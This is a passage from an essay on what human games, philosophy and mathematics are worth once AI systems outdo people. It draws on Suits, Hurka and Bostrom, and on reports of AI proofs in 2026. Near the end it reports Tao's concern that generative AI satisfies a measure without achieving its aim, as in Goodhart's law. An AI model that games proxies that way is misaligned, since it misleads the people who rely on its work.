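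Neither study followed people for years or chose people who already loved the activity. Shin Jin-seo has worked with AI every day for years and has not given up. But loving an activity may not be enough protection. A writing teacher, quoted in the discussion of Ashe's essay, describes a student who said she loved writing stories and hated having used AI for one. She first asked it to check her grammar, but it went on to suggest changes to her sentences, then to the structure, and finally offered to rewrite the whole story. She accepted each time.

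Many Go players fear losing in the way that people fear looking stupid in front of a class. Others are only curious about the best move and can look it up during an online game, and this kind of cheating is common. Ashe thinks chess handles the problem better because its websites detect cheats automatically and are willing to punish them, whereas Go servers rarely do. In Ashe's experience, cameras stopped almost everyone from cheating, even though a determined cheat could easily have evaded them. Most of the cheats apparently wanted to play properly and needed a little help to resist the temptation.

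### Suits on games

People welcome a better method in most activities, yet players need protection from a better way of playing. The Canadian philosopher Bernard Suits explained why games are different in *The Grasshopper* (1978). His short definition of playing a game is "the voluntary attempt to overcome unnecessary obstacles".

The longer definition has four parts. A game has a goal that one can describe without mentioning the game, such as getting a ball into a hole in the ground. It has permitted means of reaching that goal. Its rules forbid more efficient means in favour of less efficient ones, so a golfer may not carry the ball to the hole and drop it in. And the players accept these rules because the rules make the activity possible. Someone who walks the long way round a field to avoid a bull also accepts an inefficient route, but for a different reason, so they are not playing a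 game.

On this account, chess ruled out better methods long before there were computers. The quickest way to put an opponent's king in a hopeless position is to rearrange the pieces while the opponent is out of the room, but chess excludes that method, just as it excludes using a chess program during a game. A player who refuses a computer's help is therefore simply playing chess, whereas a firm that insisted on adding up its accounts by hand would be wasting money.

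Suits went further and claimed that a perfect world would consist of games. His hero is the grasshopper from Aesop's fable, who plays all summer while the ant works. The Grasshopper imagines a utopia where machines supply every material good on request, nobody is ill or unhappy, and people have already discovered everything. Nobody needs to work, help anyone or investigate anything, so the only activities left are those with obstacles people have chosen. One inhabitant wants to build a house and another to make scientific discoveries. Both could get the result at once from a machine, but they choose not to, which turns carpentry and science into games.

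At the end of the book, the Grasshopper has a troubling vision in which the builder and the scientist decide that their lives are hardly worth living if they are only playing games. They persuade themselves that houses built by people are better than those built by machines, and that problems solved long ago need solving again. They win others over and eventually ban the machines. Decades before AlphaGo, Suits saw that people might need to believe their work was necessary in order to enjoy it. Lee's reaction to losing suggests that some people need to believe this even about playing a game.

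### Hurka on difficulty

Suits's definition of a game doesn't explain why playing one is worth anything. In *Games and the Good* (2006), the philosopher Thomas Hurka argues that achieving something difficult is good for its own sake, and that well-designed games are good because they are difficult. He compares achievement with knowledge, where knowing a law of physics that explains and connects thousands of facts is better than knowing thousands of unconnected ones. In a difficult achievement, many steps similarly serve intermediate aims, which in turn serve a final one. A chess player who gives up a pawn on move 15 to get a better endgame on move 50 has to make the moves in between serve that plan while the opponent tries to stop it.

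The final aim of a game can be worthless. A ball in a hole or a king in a corner doesn't make the world better, so if golf and chess have any value beyond pleasure, most of it must lie in the process of achieving the aim. Games are therefore a clear test of Hurka's view. If we find excellent play admirable, and not just enjoyable, we already think that difficulty can make an activity good.

Chess is still hard for people even though machines play it better, just as a mountain with a cable car is still steep for those who walk up it. So on Hurka's account, Kasparov's defeat did not reduce the value of playing well. The account also helps explain the complaints about preparation. A player who recites 25 moves from a computer has performed a feat of memory, but did not devise the plan that gave each move its purpose.

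Hurka thinks a game is less good than an equally difficult activity with a valuable result. A surgeon's operation may be as difficult as a championship game, and it also saves a life. If machines took over surgery, surgeons who took up chess would lose part of what had made their work good, even if they played brilliantly.

Polak thinks this loss would ruin most people's lives. He tells Lederman that academics may manage on games, but that most people have no hope of finding meaning without objectives that go beyond them. Lederman answers that academics are probably worse at it than others, because they love their jobs, and mentions that he enjoys rock climbing without being particularly good at it. He agrees that meeting other people's needs is good in itself, and that a world without such work would lack something valuable. But he finds it strangely narcissistic to regret the end of disease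 because it deprives you of the chance to be a hero.

That argument answers a surgeon who would rather keep the disease, but it does not tell the surgeon how to spend their time once the disease is gone. The popularity of chess is only limited help here, because nearly everyone who plays also has a job, a family or other obligations, and even professionals earn a living from it. Chess shows that people will happily spend evenings on unnecessary obstacles. Suits's utopia would require them to build whole lives out of such obstacles, and nobody has yet tested whether they could.

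### What inquiry has in common with a game

Games survived partly because people want a contest between humans. Nobody needs the final position of a chess game for anything. The audience wanted to see whether Shin Jin-seo could hold on to his lead, and a perfect game between two copies of KataGo would not have replaced that. Lederman points out that people kept high-jumping after the invention of mechanical flight, and that the Greeks held foot races long after they had domesticated the horse. Polak objects that we care about the person in the high jump but about the product in intellectual work. Lederman replies that people may come to care about intellectual creations differently.

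They may, but that would be hard to justify for much of inquiry. A patient waiting for a drug does not care whether a person or a machine discovered it, and should not have to wait longer so that a chemist can have an interesting career. Lederman also describes William Shanks, whose case shows what can happen when people want only the product of the work. Shanks, a nineteenth-century British mathematician, calculated π to 707 places by hand but made a mistake at the 527th. He then spent years on a table of the reciprocals of prime numbers, which a machine could have produced in a day by the 1940s. Lederman feels sad about Shanks but does not grieve for calculation by hand, and few people took it up as a sport.

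Players can also agree to exclude machines, because they set the limits of the game. A game has a beginning and an end, and its rules determine who has won. Dean describes Go as a game with fixed rules and a single reward for winning, to explain how AlphaGo could learn it. That clear standard of success let machines master Go, and it also lets people keep playing without them. Researchers could hold a competition under similar rules, as schools do with examinations. But a rule at one university cannot stop a machine elsewhere from answering a research question, and once the answer is published, the question is no longer open for anyone.

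Games also have the advantage that nobody can use them up. Players can always start again, and a brilliant win leaves just as much to play for in the next game. Discoveries can be used up, because a territory, as Lederman puts it, "once seen, can't be seen first again". People still ski to the South Pole, which is a real achievement, but Roald Amundsen, who got there first in 1911, was also exploring. One of Lederman's readers, the physicist Alex Fischer, says that if AI makes him obsolete he may explore deep caves, because people can still be the first to see them. He wants more than a difficult hobby, though he realises that robots may eventually reach the caves too.

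Some of the value of inquiry survives this. A person who works through a hard problem for pleasure gains understanding, and the effort is good in Hurka's sense even if the problem has already been solved. But that person will find it harder than a chess player does to avoid consulting the machine. Looking up a move during a game wrongs an opponent who wanted to play a human being, while looking up the answer to a question you have been thinking about for a month wrongs nobody and teaches you the answer. People solving a puzzle for fun still have a reason not to look, because the answer would end the fun. Someone who wants to know whether a theory is true does not have that reason, and a rule against asking the machine would only keep them ignorant longer.

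## Philosophy and the argument for leaving discovery to better minds

Someone who wants to know whether a theory is true has good reason to ask a machine that can tell them. In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom argues that even before such a machine exists, some of the best philosophers and mathematicians should put their questions aside for a while, because more capable minds may soon be able to answer them.

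### Philosophy with a deadline

Bostrom repeats a colleague's joke that a Fields Medal, the highest honour in mathematics, shows that the winner was "capable of accomplishing something important, and that he didn't". The mathematician Olle Häggström (2014), in *Superintelligence odds and ends V*, quotes the passage at length and asks angry colleagues to keep reading, because Bostrom is not calling the winners' theorems unimportant. Bostrom argues that a discovery makes information available earlier than it otherwise would be, so its value is the value of having the information in the meantime. If somebody else would have solved the problem next month, the person who solved it today may have shown great skill without doing the world much good.

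An early answer is worth a lot if people can use it straight away, like a vaccine in an epidemic, but much less if it only helps with further theory, unless that theory is urgent too. Bostrom allows that the fundamental nature of reality may be worth knowing for its own sake. But it will still be worth knowing in thirty years, and a superintelligence would be better at investigating it. He therefore recommends "deferred gratification". Philosophers could leave some of the eternal questions to their successors and meanwhile work to improve the chances of having competent successors.

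In a footnote, Bostrom says he does not want everyone to stop doing pure mathematics or philosophy, and that it is probably very good that some people can follow their curiosity wherever it leads. His advice is for a few of the best minds, who might do more good in other work.

### What an earlier answer is worth

Suppose an answer benefits the world by an amount *b* for every year people have it. If others would find it 50 years from now, finding it today is worth 50*b*. If a machine would find it in two years, finding it today is worth only 2*b*, though the answer is just as good.

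Bostrom's argument leaves out the value of the work to the person who does it. Let *u* be the value of the understanding that people gain by finding the answer themselves, beyond what they would gain by reading the machine's answer later. Let *a* be the value of the activity, including the pleasure and the exercise of a difficult skill. The total is 50*b* + *u* + *a* without the machine and 2*b* + *u* + *a* with it. If *b* is 1 and *u* and *a* are 5 each, the total falls from 60 to 12, but the value of the work to the finder, *u* + *a*, is 10 in both cases.

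That part may be large. The philosopher Sasha Mudd argues in Prospect that people value learning apart from the knowledge it produces, because it teaches them to cope with uncertainty, assess evidence and examine their own prejudices. Bostrom could agree and still give the same advice, because a metaphysician who switches to AI safety will also have hard problems to think about and new things to understand. So *u* and *a* are reasons to stay in metaphysics only if metaphysics offers more of them.

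The advice also depends on the machine arriving soon. If there is an even chance that the answer will come from a machine in two years or from people in 50, finding it now is worth 26*b* on average. Someone who put the Riemann hypothesis aside when Bostrom's book came out in 2014 would have waited twelve years, until the proof of November 2026, and someone who put free will aside would still be waiting. A woman of eighty who wants to understand free will gets nothing from an answer that comes in thirty years, after her death.

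Bostrom's advice to leave the eternal questions applies to the period before an intelligence explosion, when philosophers have something more urgent to do. If superintelligent machines existed and people were safe and well provided for, a philosopher could spend the afternoon on free will without neglecting anything urgent. Human discoveries would then add almost nothing to what the world knew, but *u* and *a* would be reason enough to carry on. The argument from timing therefore gives little support to Chalmers's worry that intellectual work would become pointless.

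### Two teams and an old theorem

Häggström broadly accepts Bostrom's view but finds an odd consequence. Two of his friends, Svante Linusson and Johan Wästlund, announced a proof of a well-known conjecture on the same day as another team. Suppose the teams worked independently, a second proof adds nothing to the first, and the proof would have taken ten more years if neither team had worked on it. On Bostrom's view, each team's work was then worthless, because the other team would have supplied the proof anyway, even though together they gave the world the proof ten years earlier.

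The puzzle arises because the calculation measures what one team adds, given what everyone else does. That is a sensible measure for a single team, but if each team had dropped the problem because the other was working on it, the world would have lost the ten years. Philosophers who leave their questions to machines run a similar risk, because the companies that build the machines may not care much about philosophy.

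A reader of Häggström's post doubts that anyone can know which results can wait. Google's early search engine relied on the Perron–Frobenius theorem, which is now more than a hundred years old. The theorem could have arrived fifty years later without affecting Google, but not two hundred. In terms of the example, *b* was low for decades and then became very high, and nobody could have predicted when. Häggström replies that researchers always have to choose their problems under uncertainty. That is true, but it also means that Bostrom's calculation will often multiply one guess by another.

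Häggström also considers the objection that the value of mathematics lies mainly in the human process of discovery. He finds this arbitrary and doubts that it would persuade taxpayers, because hardly anyone except professional mathematicians can enjoy the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. This is a good reply to a mathematician asking for public money, but it has less force in a world of plenty, where mathematicians could spend their time as they liked without anyone's permission.

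### Priority, service and understanding

Lederman's grief about AI resembles the grief he saw in Val Camonica for its dying dialects. He grew up believing that making a discovery was one of the ways a life could go well. His heroes were polar explorers. Robert Falcon Scott reached the South Pole a month after Roald Amundsen and was devastated to have got there "without the reward of priority". If discovery is valuable in its own right, machines that discovered everything first would deprive people of one kind of good life. Part of Lederman would like discovery to have this value, but he has come to think it doesn't. He thinks a discovery matters because of what it brings about, such as joy for the discoverer, understanding, or the solution to a practical problem.

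He asks us to imagine learning that an alien discovered penicillin thousands of years before Alexander Fleming. We would not think Fleming's life any worse for it, because Fleming saved thousands of people, perhaps millions, and the alien saved none of them.

The example is convincing about Fleming but proves less than Lederman needs. The alien told nobody, so Fleming was still the first to give penicillin to human beings, and people who care about priority usually care about being first in their own community. Machines, unlike the alien, would publish their results. Suppose instead that the alien had left crates of penicillin, with instructions, at every hospital in 1900. Fleming's discovery in 1928 would then have saved nobody, and it would be natural to think his life had lost something. But he would have lost both his priority and his usefulness, so this version cannot show which mattered.

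A discovery with no practical use is a better test. Suppose two mathematicians prove different useless theorems with equal effort, pleasure and understanding. One never learns that a stranger proved her theorem thirty years earlier in an obscure journal. Her life does not seem to have gone much worse than the other's. This supports Lederman's view that priority matters little by itself, although only the other mathematician added to human knowledge.

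Lederman thinks differently about service, or work that meets other people's needs, and regards its end as a real loss. In Karel Čapek's play *R.U.R.* (1920), which introduced the modern word "robot", an engineer objects to a plan to free everyone from labour because there was "something good in service". Lederman has some sympathy with this objection, but he denies that the loss would outweigh the gains, partly because most jobs are bad. His example is Luo Huazhang, a former factory worker in Sichuan who could not find a job that left him any time for himself. Luo cycled to Tibet and back and wrote a post praising "lying flat", which many overworked young people in China took up. Philosophy professors have unusually pleasant work, so they may overestimate how much other people would miss theirs.

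Of the things people value in intellectual work, understanding would lose the least if better minds made the discoveries. Knowing how penicillin works may matter mainly because of the cures, but Lederman thinks that understanding mathematics or the nature of our existence is plausibly good in itself, whoever discovered it first. He gives a religious parallel from the Pali Canon, a collection of Buddhist scriptures, in which seeing that all conditioned things are impermanent leads a person away from suffering, even if others saw it first.

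He finds little personal consolation in this. "I was trained to produce knowledge, not merely to acquire it," he writes, and he expects that an automated champion of philosophy would make him feel as Lee Sedol felt about Go. He also thinks a later culture will rightly revise the values he and Lee grew up with.

Hurka's point that a game can be worth playing even when its aim is worthless may explain why someone would grieve for priority after deciding that it has no value of its own. Priority may similarly have been an aim of no great worth that organised decades of worthwhile effort. If Lederman lost it, he would lose the life he had built around it, and he could reasonably regret that while still believing everything he says about Fleming.

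### How good the machines are

In May 2025, the philosophers Kevin Scharp and Benjamin Levinstein were trying to automate the whole process of producing a publishable paper. The University of Illinois' *Deep Thinking in an Age of Artificial Thought* (2025) describes how they combined more than 50 calls to AI systems, hoping to get a paper at the press of a button. Scharp admitted that they had not yet succeeded.

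Leiter Reports' *Philosopher Daniel Greco is training AI systems to replace him* (2026) quotes Greco, whom AI companies had paid to find mistakes in their models' answers. By June 2026, he found that it took hours of expert work to find mistakes in the best models' answers. He asked a model what difficulties would face someone who accepted both a particular theory of the mind and the argument that the universe shows signs of design. Philosophers seldom discuss the two together, so the model could not simply summarise what others had written, yet its answer was better than he would have expected from his graduate students. Some readers disagreed. One, who had tested only a free version of Claude, said its answers did not hold up under questioning, and another found that the best models could survey an issue but could not plan a good paper.

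In August, the journal *Philosophy & Public Affairs* knowingly published an article that Claude had mostly written. In *Philosophy Journal Publishes Largely AI-Authored Article*, Goldstein compares his role to that of a heavy-handed supervisor working with a PhD student. He supplied the thesis, developed some of the arguments and corrected errors. By the end of the month, the journal had banned AI-authored work, according to Daily Nous' *After Experiment, Journal Decides to Prohibit AI-Authored Content*.

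Greco argues that the world can gain from machines that are good at philosophy even if philosophers lose their jobs. People might meet in salons to discuss philosophical questions without paying a professor tuition. He grants that something can be lost, and cites the American folk tale of John Henry, in which a steam drill replaces a railway worker and the skill he took pride in. A reader at Leiter Reports replies that the salons do not make up for this loss, because they benefit amateurs while the loss falls on people who had become excellent at philosophy and at teaching it. Both may be right, since Greco is arguing about the balance of gains and losses and the reader about a loss in one respect.

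### Whether philosophy has answers to wait for

Licon (2025), in *Synthetic Socrates and the Philosophers of the Future*, draws Bostrom's conclusion more directly. He suggests that if philosophers prize deep truths about free choice or right and wrong, perhaps they should leave the search to artificial philosophers, since people have been delegating tasks for thousands of years. Lederman accepts the premise about truth, since he thinks philosophy aims at the truth as much as physics does.

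The philosopher Daniel Kaufman rejects that picture in *Some skepticism about AI enthusiasm among philosophers* (2026). He points out that philosophers have disagreed for millennia about every major question, and that theories keep coming back after someone has supposedly refuted them. He concludes that philosophy will never produce a "pile of truths". He thinks it is much more like literature, where it matters whose voice we are hearing.

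If he is right, Bostrom's calculation does not apply to most philosophy, because nobody else would have produced the same work later. If Montaigne had not written his essays, for example, nobody else would have. A machine might write better essays, but they would be different works and would not replace his.

In reply to Kaufman, David Wallace argues that the lack of progress is an illusion. Philosophers used to ask whether matter consists of atoms and whether the complexity of living things requires a designer. People made enormous progress on these questions and then largely stopped counting them as philosophy. The remaining questions look unanswerable because nobody has yet learned how to answer them. Wallace's examples show that some philosophical questions have answers, but not that the remaining ones do. Experiments established the atomic theory, but it is hard to think of one that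 would show what makes a promise binding.

Other replies describe a more modest kind of progress. A. B. Jimenez-Cordero observes that philosophers who cannot say which theory of mind is true still know what is wrong with each one. Behaviourists, for instance, identify pain with a tendency to behave in certain ways, so they have trouble accounting for imaginary Spartans who feel pain but never show it. Finding such problems means testing many theories against many objections, and Jimenez-Cordero expects machines to become better at this than people. Another reader imagines a completed philosophy that would resemble a set of mathematical systems, showing what follows from each set of starting points but not which to adopt.

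If machines finished that work, people would still have a real task. A machine might save someone years by showing them that their views on animals contradicted their views on abortion, but they would still have to decide which to give up.

Wallace also asks what makes a philosophical book valuable. Daniel Dennett's *Elbow Room*, on free will, might be valuable mainly for its effect on readers or for the thinking Dennett did in writing it. In a further reply, Mitchell-Yellin suggests that readers and authors can reasonably give different answers, since a reader may not care how a book came to exist, while its author cares very much. In the earlier example, readers receive *b* and authors have *u* and *a*. Machines could give readers as much as they wanted without giving authors any reason to stop writing.

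### Taking a machine's word for it

Deferring to someone means believing something because they believe it and are better placed to know. People defer to engineers whenever they cross a bridge. Lederman thinks philosophy is different. Even if machines took over the work of finding new arguments, he writes, "We need to weigh the arguments for ourselves, and make up our own minds".

If philosophy aims at truth, people need a reason to keep doing it themselves once machines do it better. Suppose you are right 60% of the time on certain yes-or-no questions, a machine is right 90% of the time, and your mistakes are independent of the machine's. On average, you will disagree on 42 out of 100 questions, and the machine will be right on 36 of those, or six out of seven. Someone who cared only about having true beliefs would therefore adopt the machine's answer whenever they disagreed with it.

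The weak point is the figure of 90%, because nobody can check answers in ethics the way anyone can check a forecaster's record. In *Can AI do philosophy?*, Bentham's Bulldog gives perhaps a 60% chance that people could in principle build AI systems that find the right answers to important moral questions, and describes two ways to do it. In the first, philosophers would train machines somewhat better at philosophy than themselves, those machines would judge the next generation, and so on. This relies on people being able to recognise better philosophy than they can write. The second, which Bentham's Bulldog credits to Carl Shulman, is to build several superintelligent systems that reason in different ways, find out which does best on questions that people can check, and trust that one on the rest.

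As the post acknowledges, both proposals could fail because an ideal Kantian and an ideal utilitarian might reason equally well from different starting points and still disagree. Shulman's test has another problem, which is that a habit of mind that helps predict elections may not help with the ethics of promising. Agreement among systems that reasoned very differently would be better evidence, although they might share the same prejudices if they had all learned from the same human writing.

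One reader of the post predicts that a superintelligence will tell us there are no objective moral facts, and that philosophers like the post's author will refuse to accept this. If they had strong independent evidence that the superintelligence was reliable, they would be wrong to dismiss its conclusion. But they could accept it and still have most of their philosophical work to do.

Suppose a machine with an excellent record tells a woman that a promise she made to her dying mother no longer binds her. She may be right to believe it. But if she doesn't know why the promise no longer binds her, she can't explain herself to her brother, or tell whether the same holds for a promise she made to her father. Much of the benefit of a moral or philosophical truth comes from understanding the reasons for it, whereas a patient gets the full benefit of a drug without knowing any chemistry. The machine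 can give her the reasons, but she has to think them through herself. So people can have reason to do philosophy themselves even if it aims at truth, as Lederman says. The same is true of physics for anyone who wants to understand why the sky is blue.

People can also lose their independence without deciding to defer. A speech at the University of Oxford (2026) compares the danger to watching one cat video and still being there half an hour later, and imagines the same drift in every part of life as people consult chatbots about everything. The speaker's model for better AI is joint philosophical inquiry. A good partner may well change your mind, but does so by asking questions that you then have to answer.

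### Results that people cannot follow

So far the machine has been able to explain itself. Daily Nous' *A Meta-Epistemological Reason for Rejecting AI-Written Philosophy* (2026) includes an example of a reader who could not be sure of that. The reader had asked Claude to complete some half-written papers, sometimes found its reasoning hard to follow, and realised they had no confidence that it made sense. With human authors, they had always assumed that a difficult passage would be worth the effort. The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel, whose argument they were discussing, holds that expert human authorship is evidence that a text deserves attention. That evidence would be much weaker if machines became better philosophers than people, but readers would still need some reason to work through a text they might not be able to understand. Mathematicians already face this problem with machine proofs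 that nobody understands.

The science fiction writer Ted Chiang (2000) imagined a world in which the problem is permanent. His story "Catching crumbs from the table", published in *Nature*, is written as an editorial in a scientific journal that has received no original research for 25 years. Genetically altered "metahumans" now do all the important science and share it directly from brain to brain. Ordinary scientists get only translations, which puzzle even the most brilliant of them. Some have left science, and the rest interpret what the metahumans have done. They decipher old metahuman papers, take devices apart to see how they work, and monitor a vast particle collider under the Gobi Desert with a neutrino detector that they also do not understand.

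Critics in the story call this a waste of time, like Native Americans researching bronze smelting when European steel was already available. The editorial replies that humans live in an economy of abundance and are not competing with metahumans, so they lose nothing by doing this work. Interpretation adds to what humans know, just as original research did. Humans might also notice uses that metahumans overlook, such as a treatment that would gradually raise an ordinary adult to the metahuman level.

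Chiang's scientists can still be right or wrong, and experiments have confirmed one of their decipherments. They can even have priority, since someone has to be the first human to work out what a paper means. But they owe much of this to the metahumans' indifference. If the metahumans cared to write a good textbook, there would be little reason to decipher their papers. And if some results were too complex for any textbook to convey to humans, deciphering would presumably fail too. Interpretation is most worthwhile when people can understand a result, but only after long effort. A patient machine could help them, though they would still have to make the effort.

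The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter, who wrote *Gödel, Escher, Bach*, fears that people will be left with nothing they can understand. In Quartz's *Q&A*, he was already imagining computers that would see us as we see cockroaches or fleas. By 2023 he thought such computers might arrive within five years, or twenty. In the interview transcribed in *Douglas Hofstadter changes his mind on deep learning and AI*, he says that machines may become "as incomprehensible to us as we are to cockroaches", and that he thinks about this every day. He once expected computers to take hundreds of years to come close to the human mind, but their speed and knowledge now make him feel inferior, almost as if people deserved to be eclipsed.

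The comparison with cockroaches is exaggerated in one respect. Unlike cockroaches, people can recognize that they don't understand something and ask for an explanation. They also already live with much that they don't understand. Most people will never follow the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, and this doesn't distress them.

At present, they know that other people can follow it. Lederman describes his own research as a backwater and says he cannot follow every detail of the leading work elsewhere, but he understands enough to feel that he belongs to a common effort to advance knowledge. In a future of incomprehensible machines, he would lose that feeling. This loss differs from the loss of priority and would affect many more people, because a schoolteacher or a reader of popular science can share in that effort without discovering anything. Good explanations from the machines could prevent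 some of this loss, but they would help little with results that no human could grasp.

Hofstadter was still frightened in 2025. In *Hofstadter on Strange Loops, Beauty, Free Will, AI, God, Utopia and Gaza*, Horgan (2025) records that around 1993 Hofstadter wrote an essay called "Who will be we, in 2493?", about whether our artificial successors would count as "us". He later changed the date to 2093, and now wonders about 2033. Yet in the same interview he calls beauty the supreme goal of his life, which he pursues in ways ranging from composing for the piano to dancing salsa at what he calls a very amateurish level. He says the dancing counts fully and no machine could make it count less. Understanding a theory is different, because someone can dance badly and still be dancing, but someone who cannot follow a theory at all does not understand it even a little.

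## Mathematics in 2026 and what remains for people to do

On 20 November 2026, mathematicians gained a proof of their most famous conjecture, but none of them could follow the proof. Hofstadter's fear of results that people cannot understand had come true in mathematics, at least for the time being. By then many mathematicians were asking what they wanted from mathematics, and whether they could still have it if machines found the proofs.

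### From test problems to the Riemann hypothesis

First Proof tests AI systems on research problems that mathematicians have solved but never put online, so the systems cannot have seen the answers. The mathematician Terence Tao summarises the results of its second batch of ten problems in *Mathematics in the Age of AI* (2026). Four systems tried the problems, using models that were publicly available on 28 May, and experts refereed the solutions. For seven of the ten problems, at least one system produced a solution that was essentially flawless or needed only minor revisions, at a cost of tens to hundreds of dollars per problem. The best single system may have solved fewer than seven, because that total combines the results of all four.

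People had already solved those ten problems. On 8 September OpenAI announced a solution to one that nobody had solved, the Navier–Stokes problem, which is one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems and carries a million-dollar prize. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids flow. The solution shows that, under a suitable outside force, the equations can break down and give a fluid infinite speed. OpenAI wrote out its results in full in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step of a proof (Computational Complexity, *Navier-Stokes and Lean*, 2026). In October it released another 377 results, most of them from a single prompt (Torres, *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*, 2026).

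The Riemann hypothesis, another Millennium problem, is about how regularly primes are spread among the whole numbers. A function called the logarithmic integral estimates how many primes there are up to any number x. For a million, the estimate is about 78,628 and the true count is 78,498, an error of 130. The hypothesis implies that from x = 2,657 onwards the error is always less than (√x ln x)/8π, which is about 550 at a million. Only a proof can show that this bound always holds, because computers can check it only for one number after another.

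On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude, written in 17 million lines of Lean code. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified the proof as correct the next day. (Mathlib is a shared library of mathematics in Lean.) Dozens of people had compiled the code, several independent checkers had accepted the proof, and two programs had confirmed that it proved the Riemann hypothesis and not some similar statement.

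### Excitement, refusal and doubt

After the Navier–Stokes announcement, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson wrote that if he ever proved another theorem, he did not expect it to be "because I'm actually needed to prove it". Quanta Magazine's *Is AI the End of Math As We Know It?* (2026) quotes him among many who felt grief, confusion or fear. Aaronson can still prove theorems, and those he has proved are still true, but he has lost the sense that anyone needs him to prove more.

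Students, unlike Aaronson, have not yet had a career to look back on. Two days after the announcement, Ken Ono, a mathematician who had left academia for an AI start-up, warned an audience of about 150 at Berkeley that the profession the students were entering "might not even exist". The audience was angry and interrupted every slide with more questions. Some of that anger was surely about jobs, which would matter less if everyone were well provided for.

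In *To grieve, or not to grieve?* (Xena, 2026), Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London describes a PhD student who was stuck on a lemma, a small theorem that helps to prove a larger one. ChatGPT proved it at the first attempt, and the student wondered what the point of it all was, a doubt that a guaranteed income would not have resolved.

Peter Scholze, a Fields Medalist, told a panel that he will not use AI and will "die on that hill". He belongs to an association of mathematicians who, according to Buzzard, worry about what AI is doing to mathematics and the planet, and what it might do to humanity. Scholze also gave the panel an example involving elliptic curves, which come from a certain kind of cubic equation. A curve's rank measures how plentiful its solutions in fractions are. When Noam Elkies and Zev Klagsbrun found a curve of rank 29, they could explain its construction geometrically.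 The new curves of rank 30 and 31 came only as equations, and Scholze said, "We didn't learn anything really."

Buzzard wakes up every morning excited about the future of his field, now that language models are solving hard problems that people could not. He has more reason than most to feel displaced. In 2024 he started a project to write out the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean, which he expected to take years. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* reports that Claude did it in 11 days, in 13 million lines, proving 29,500 intermediate theorems. Perhaps Buzzard wanted the formal proof to exist more than he wanted to write it himself, and people who feel that way lose little when a machine finishes first.

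He sorts his colleagues' reactions into the stages of grief and puts Scholze's refusal under "denial". He says he means no criticism, and that many of them would deny they are grieving. The label does not suit Scholze, who did not deny that the new results existed but complained about what they lacked. Lear refused to treat Plenty Coups's remark as a mere symptom of misery, and mathematicians' reasons should not be treated as mere symptoms of grief either.

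### Thurston on what counts as success

Many mathematicians now answer these doubts by citing *On Proof and Progress in Mathematics*, a 1994 essay by the topologist William Thurston. He wrote that mathematicians succeed if their work helps people to "understand and think more clearly and effectively about math", and that they are not trying to meet "some abstract production quota" of theorems.

Thurston had learned this partly from his early work on foliations, which are ways of dividing a space into layers, like the pages of a book. He proved one theorem after another, and within a few years other mathematicians were leaving the subject because they thought he was finishing it off. He believed that plenty of interesting questions remained, but he had published results without conveying the way of thinking behind them. When he moved on to three-dimensional spaces, he put more effort into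 sharing his ideas. He was also slow to publish some of the proofs he knew, which left room for others to earn credit, and the field flourished.

One very fast mathematician was enough to drive people out of a field. A machine that proved everything first could do the same to many fields at once, unless somebody took similar care with the ideas. In *Fundamental Mathematics in the Age of AI*, Collas (2026) suggests that mathematicians who mourn the theorems are mourning the wrong thing, because he sees human understanding as the product of mathematical work and theorems and proofs as its residue.

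### Tao on goals that used to agree

Tao lectured on this subject in Philadelphia on 24 July, at the International Congress of Mathematicians, the field's largest meeting. *Mathematicians confront the AI apocalypse* (Howlett, 2026) describes many in the audience as completely disoriented. Days earlier, Claude had disproved a long-standing conjecture with an equation short enough for a tweet. In an essay based on the lecture, Tao asked readers to assume that AI would soon do a reasonable share of research mathematics, and then to consider what mathematicians wanted. He dated the essay 18 August, three weeks before the Navier–Stokes solution and three months before the Riemann proof, and did not try to predict such results.

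His list of goals includes solving problems, developing theories, understanding the world, training the next generation and making things of lasting beauty. In the past, progress towards one goal usually brought progress towards the others. Someone who solved a hard problem often invented a technique, students learned it, and eventually somebody wrote a textbook. Mathematicians could therefore reward solutions as a proxy for progress towards the other goals.

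Goodhart's law says that a proxy tends to fail when people aim at it directly. For example, a school can judge its teaching by exam results until teachers start to teach only what is in the exam. Tao gives two reasons why AI makes this likely in mathematics. Generative AI is designed to produce output that looks satisfactory, so it is unusually good at meeting a measure without achieving what the measure was meant to track. AI companies also profit from achievements that are easy to demonstrate and quote. AI might therefore solve a famous problem without producing a technique that people can use, helping to train a student or adding to a textbook.

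To show what the old proxy left out, Tao starts with the simplest goal, *generating* as many solutions as possible, and revises it each time it fails. Taken literally, this goal rewards wrong answers. Mathematicians with public email addresses regularly receive supposed proofs of the Riemann hypothesis. So somebody must also *verify* each solution, which Lean has made much easier. But nobody may understand a proof even if it is correct. A website that collects the problems of the mathematician Paul Erdős already had dozens of AI-generated submissions, some from people who said they were not qualified to check them.

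Somebody must therefore *explain* the proof. Tao found that AI systems wrote almost flawless sentences but dwelt on trivialities and hurried past the interesting steps. He also warns that an explanation can be too smooth. When human authors have struggled with a step, the text usually shows it, perhaps in an apology or an unusually careful lemma, so readers know where to slow down. As a young man, Tao struggled through the papers of Jean Bourgain and covered at least one page with frustrated notes, but he eventually understood how Bourgain thought.

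Even a clear proof adds little to a field until other mathematicians accept it and use it in their own work. In 1952 the schoolteacher Kurt Heegner solved a problem that went back to Gauss, but mathematicians disregarded his proof, which was essentially right, until after his death. In *Human Mathematics in the Age of Reasoning Machines*, the number theorist Akshay Venkatesh suggests that Heegner's unfashionable style, his position as an outsider, and some imprecision in the older work he relied on may have counted against him.

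The slowest stage is *absorbing* a result into the standard theory. Mathematicians restate it in its natural generality, connect it to related results and find "its right proof rather than its first proof". Students no longer learn calculus from Newton's own writings, because later generations found better ways to present it. Tao considers absorption the most valuable stage and the one AI tools can speed up least. He adds that AI systems learned their mathematics from theories that people had already rewritten in this way.

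The later stages depend on experts who have little time. If specialists could properly digest 40 new results a year, OpenAI's October release alone would keep them busy for more than nine years. Tao calls this a change from scarcity to "proof abundance". He would respond by giving less credit for being first and more for explaining, refereeing and rewriting. He also proposes that authors publish a result only if they can give a clear, expert-level talk about it.

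### Whether mathematicians have moved the goalposts

Some people on social media suspect that mathematicians say the point of mathematics is understanding in order to save themselves. In these critics' view, mathematicians held that the point was to prove theorems while people were best at it, and changed their answer once machines became better.

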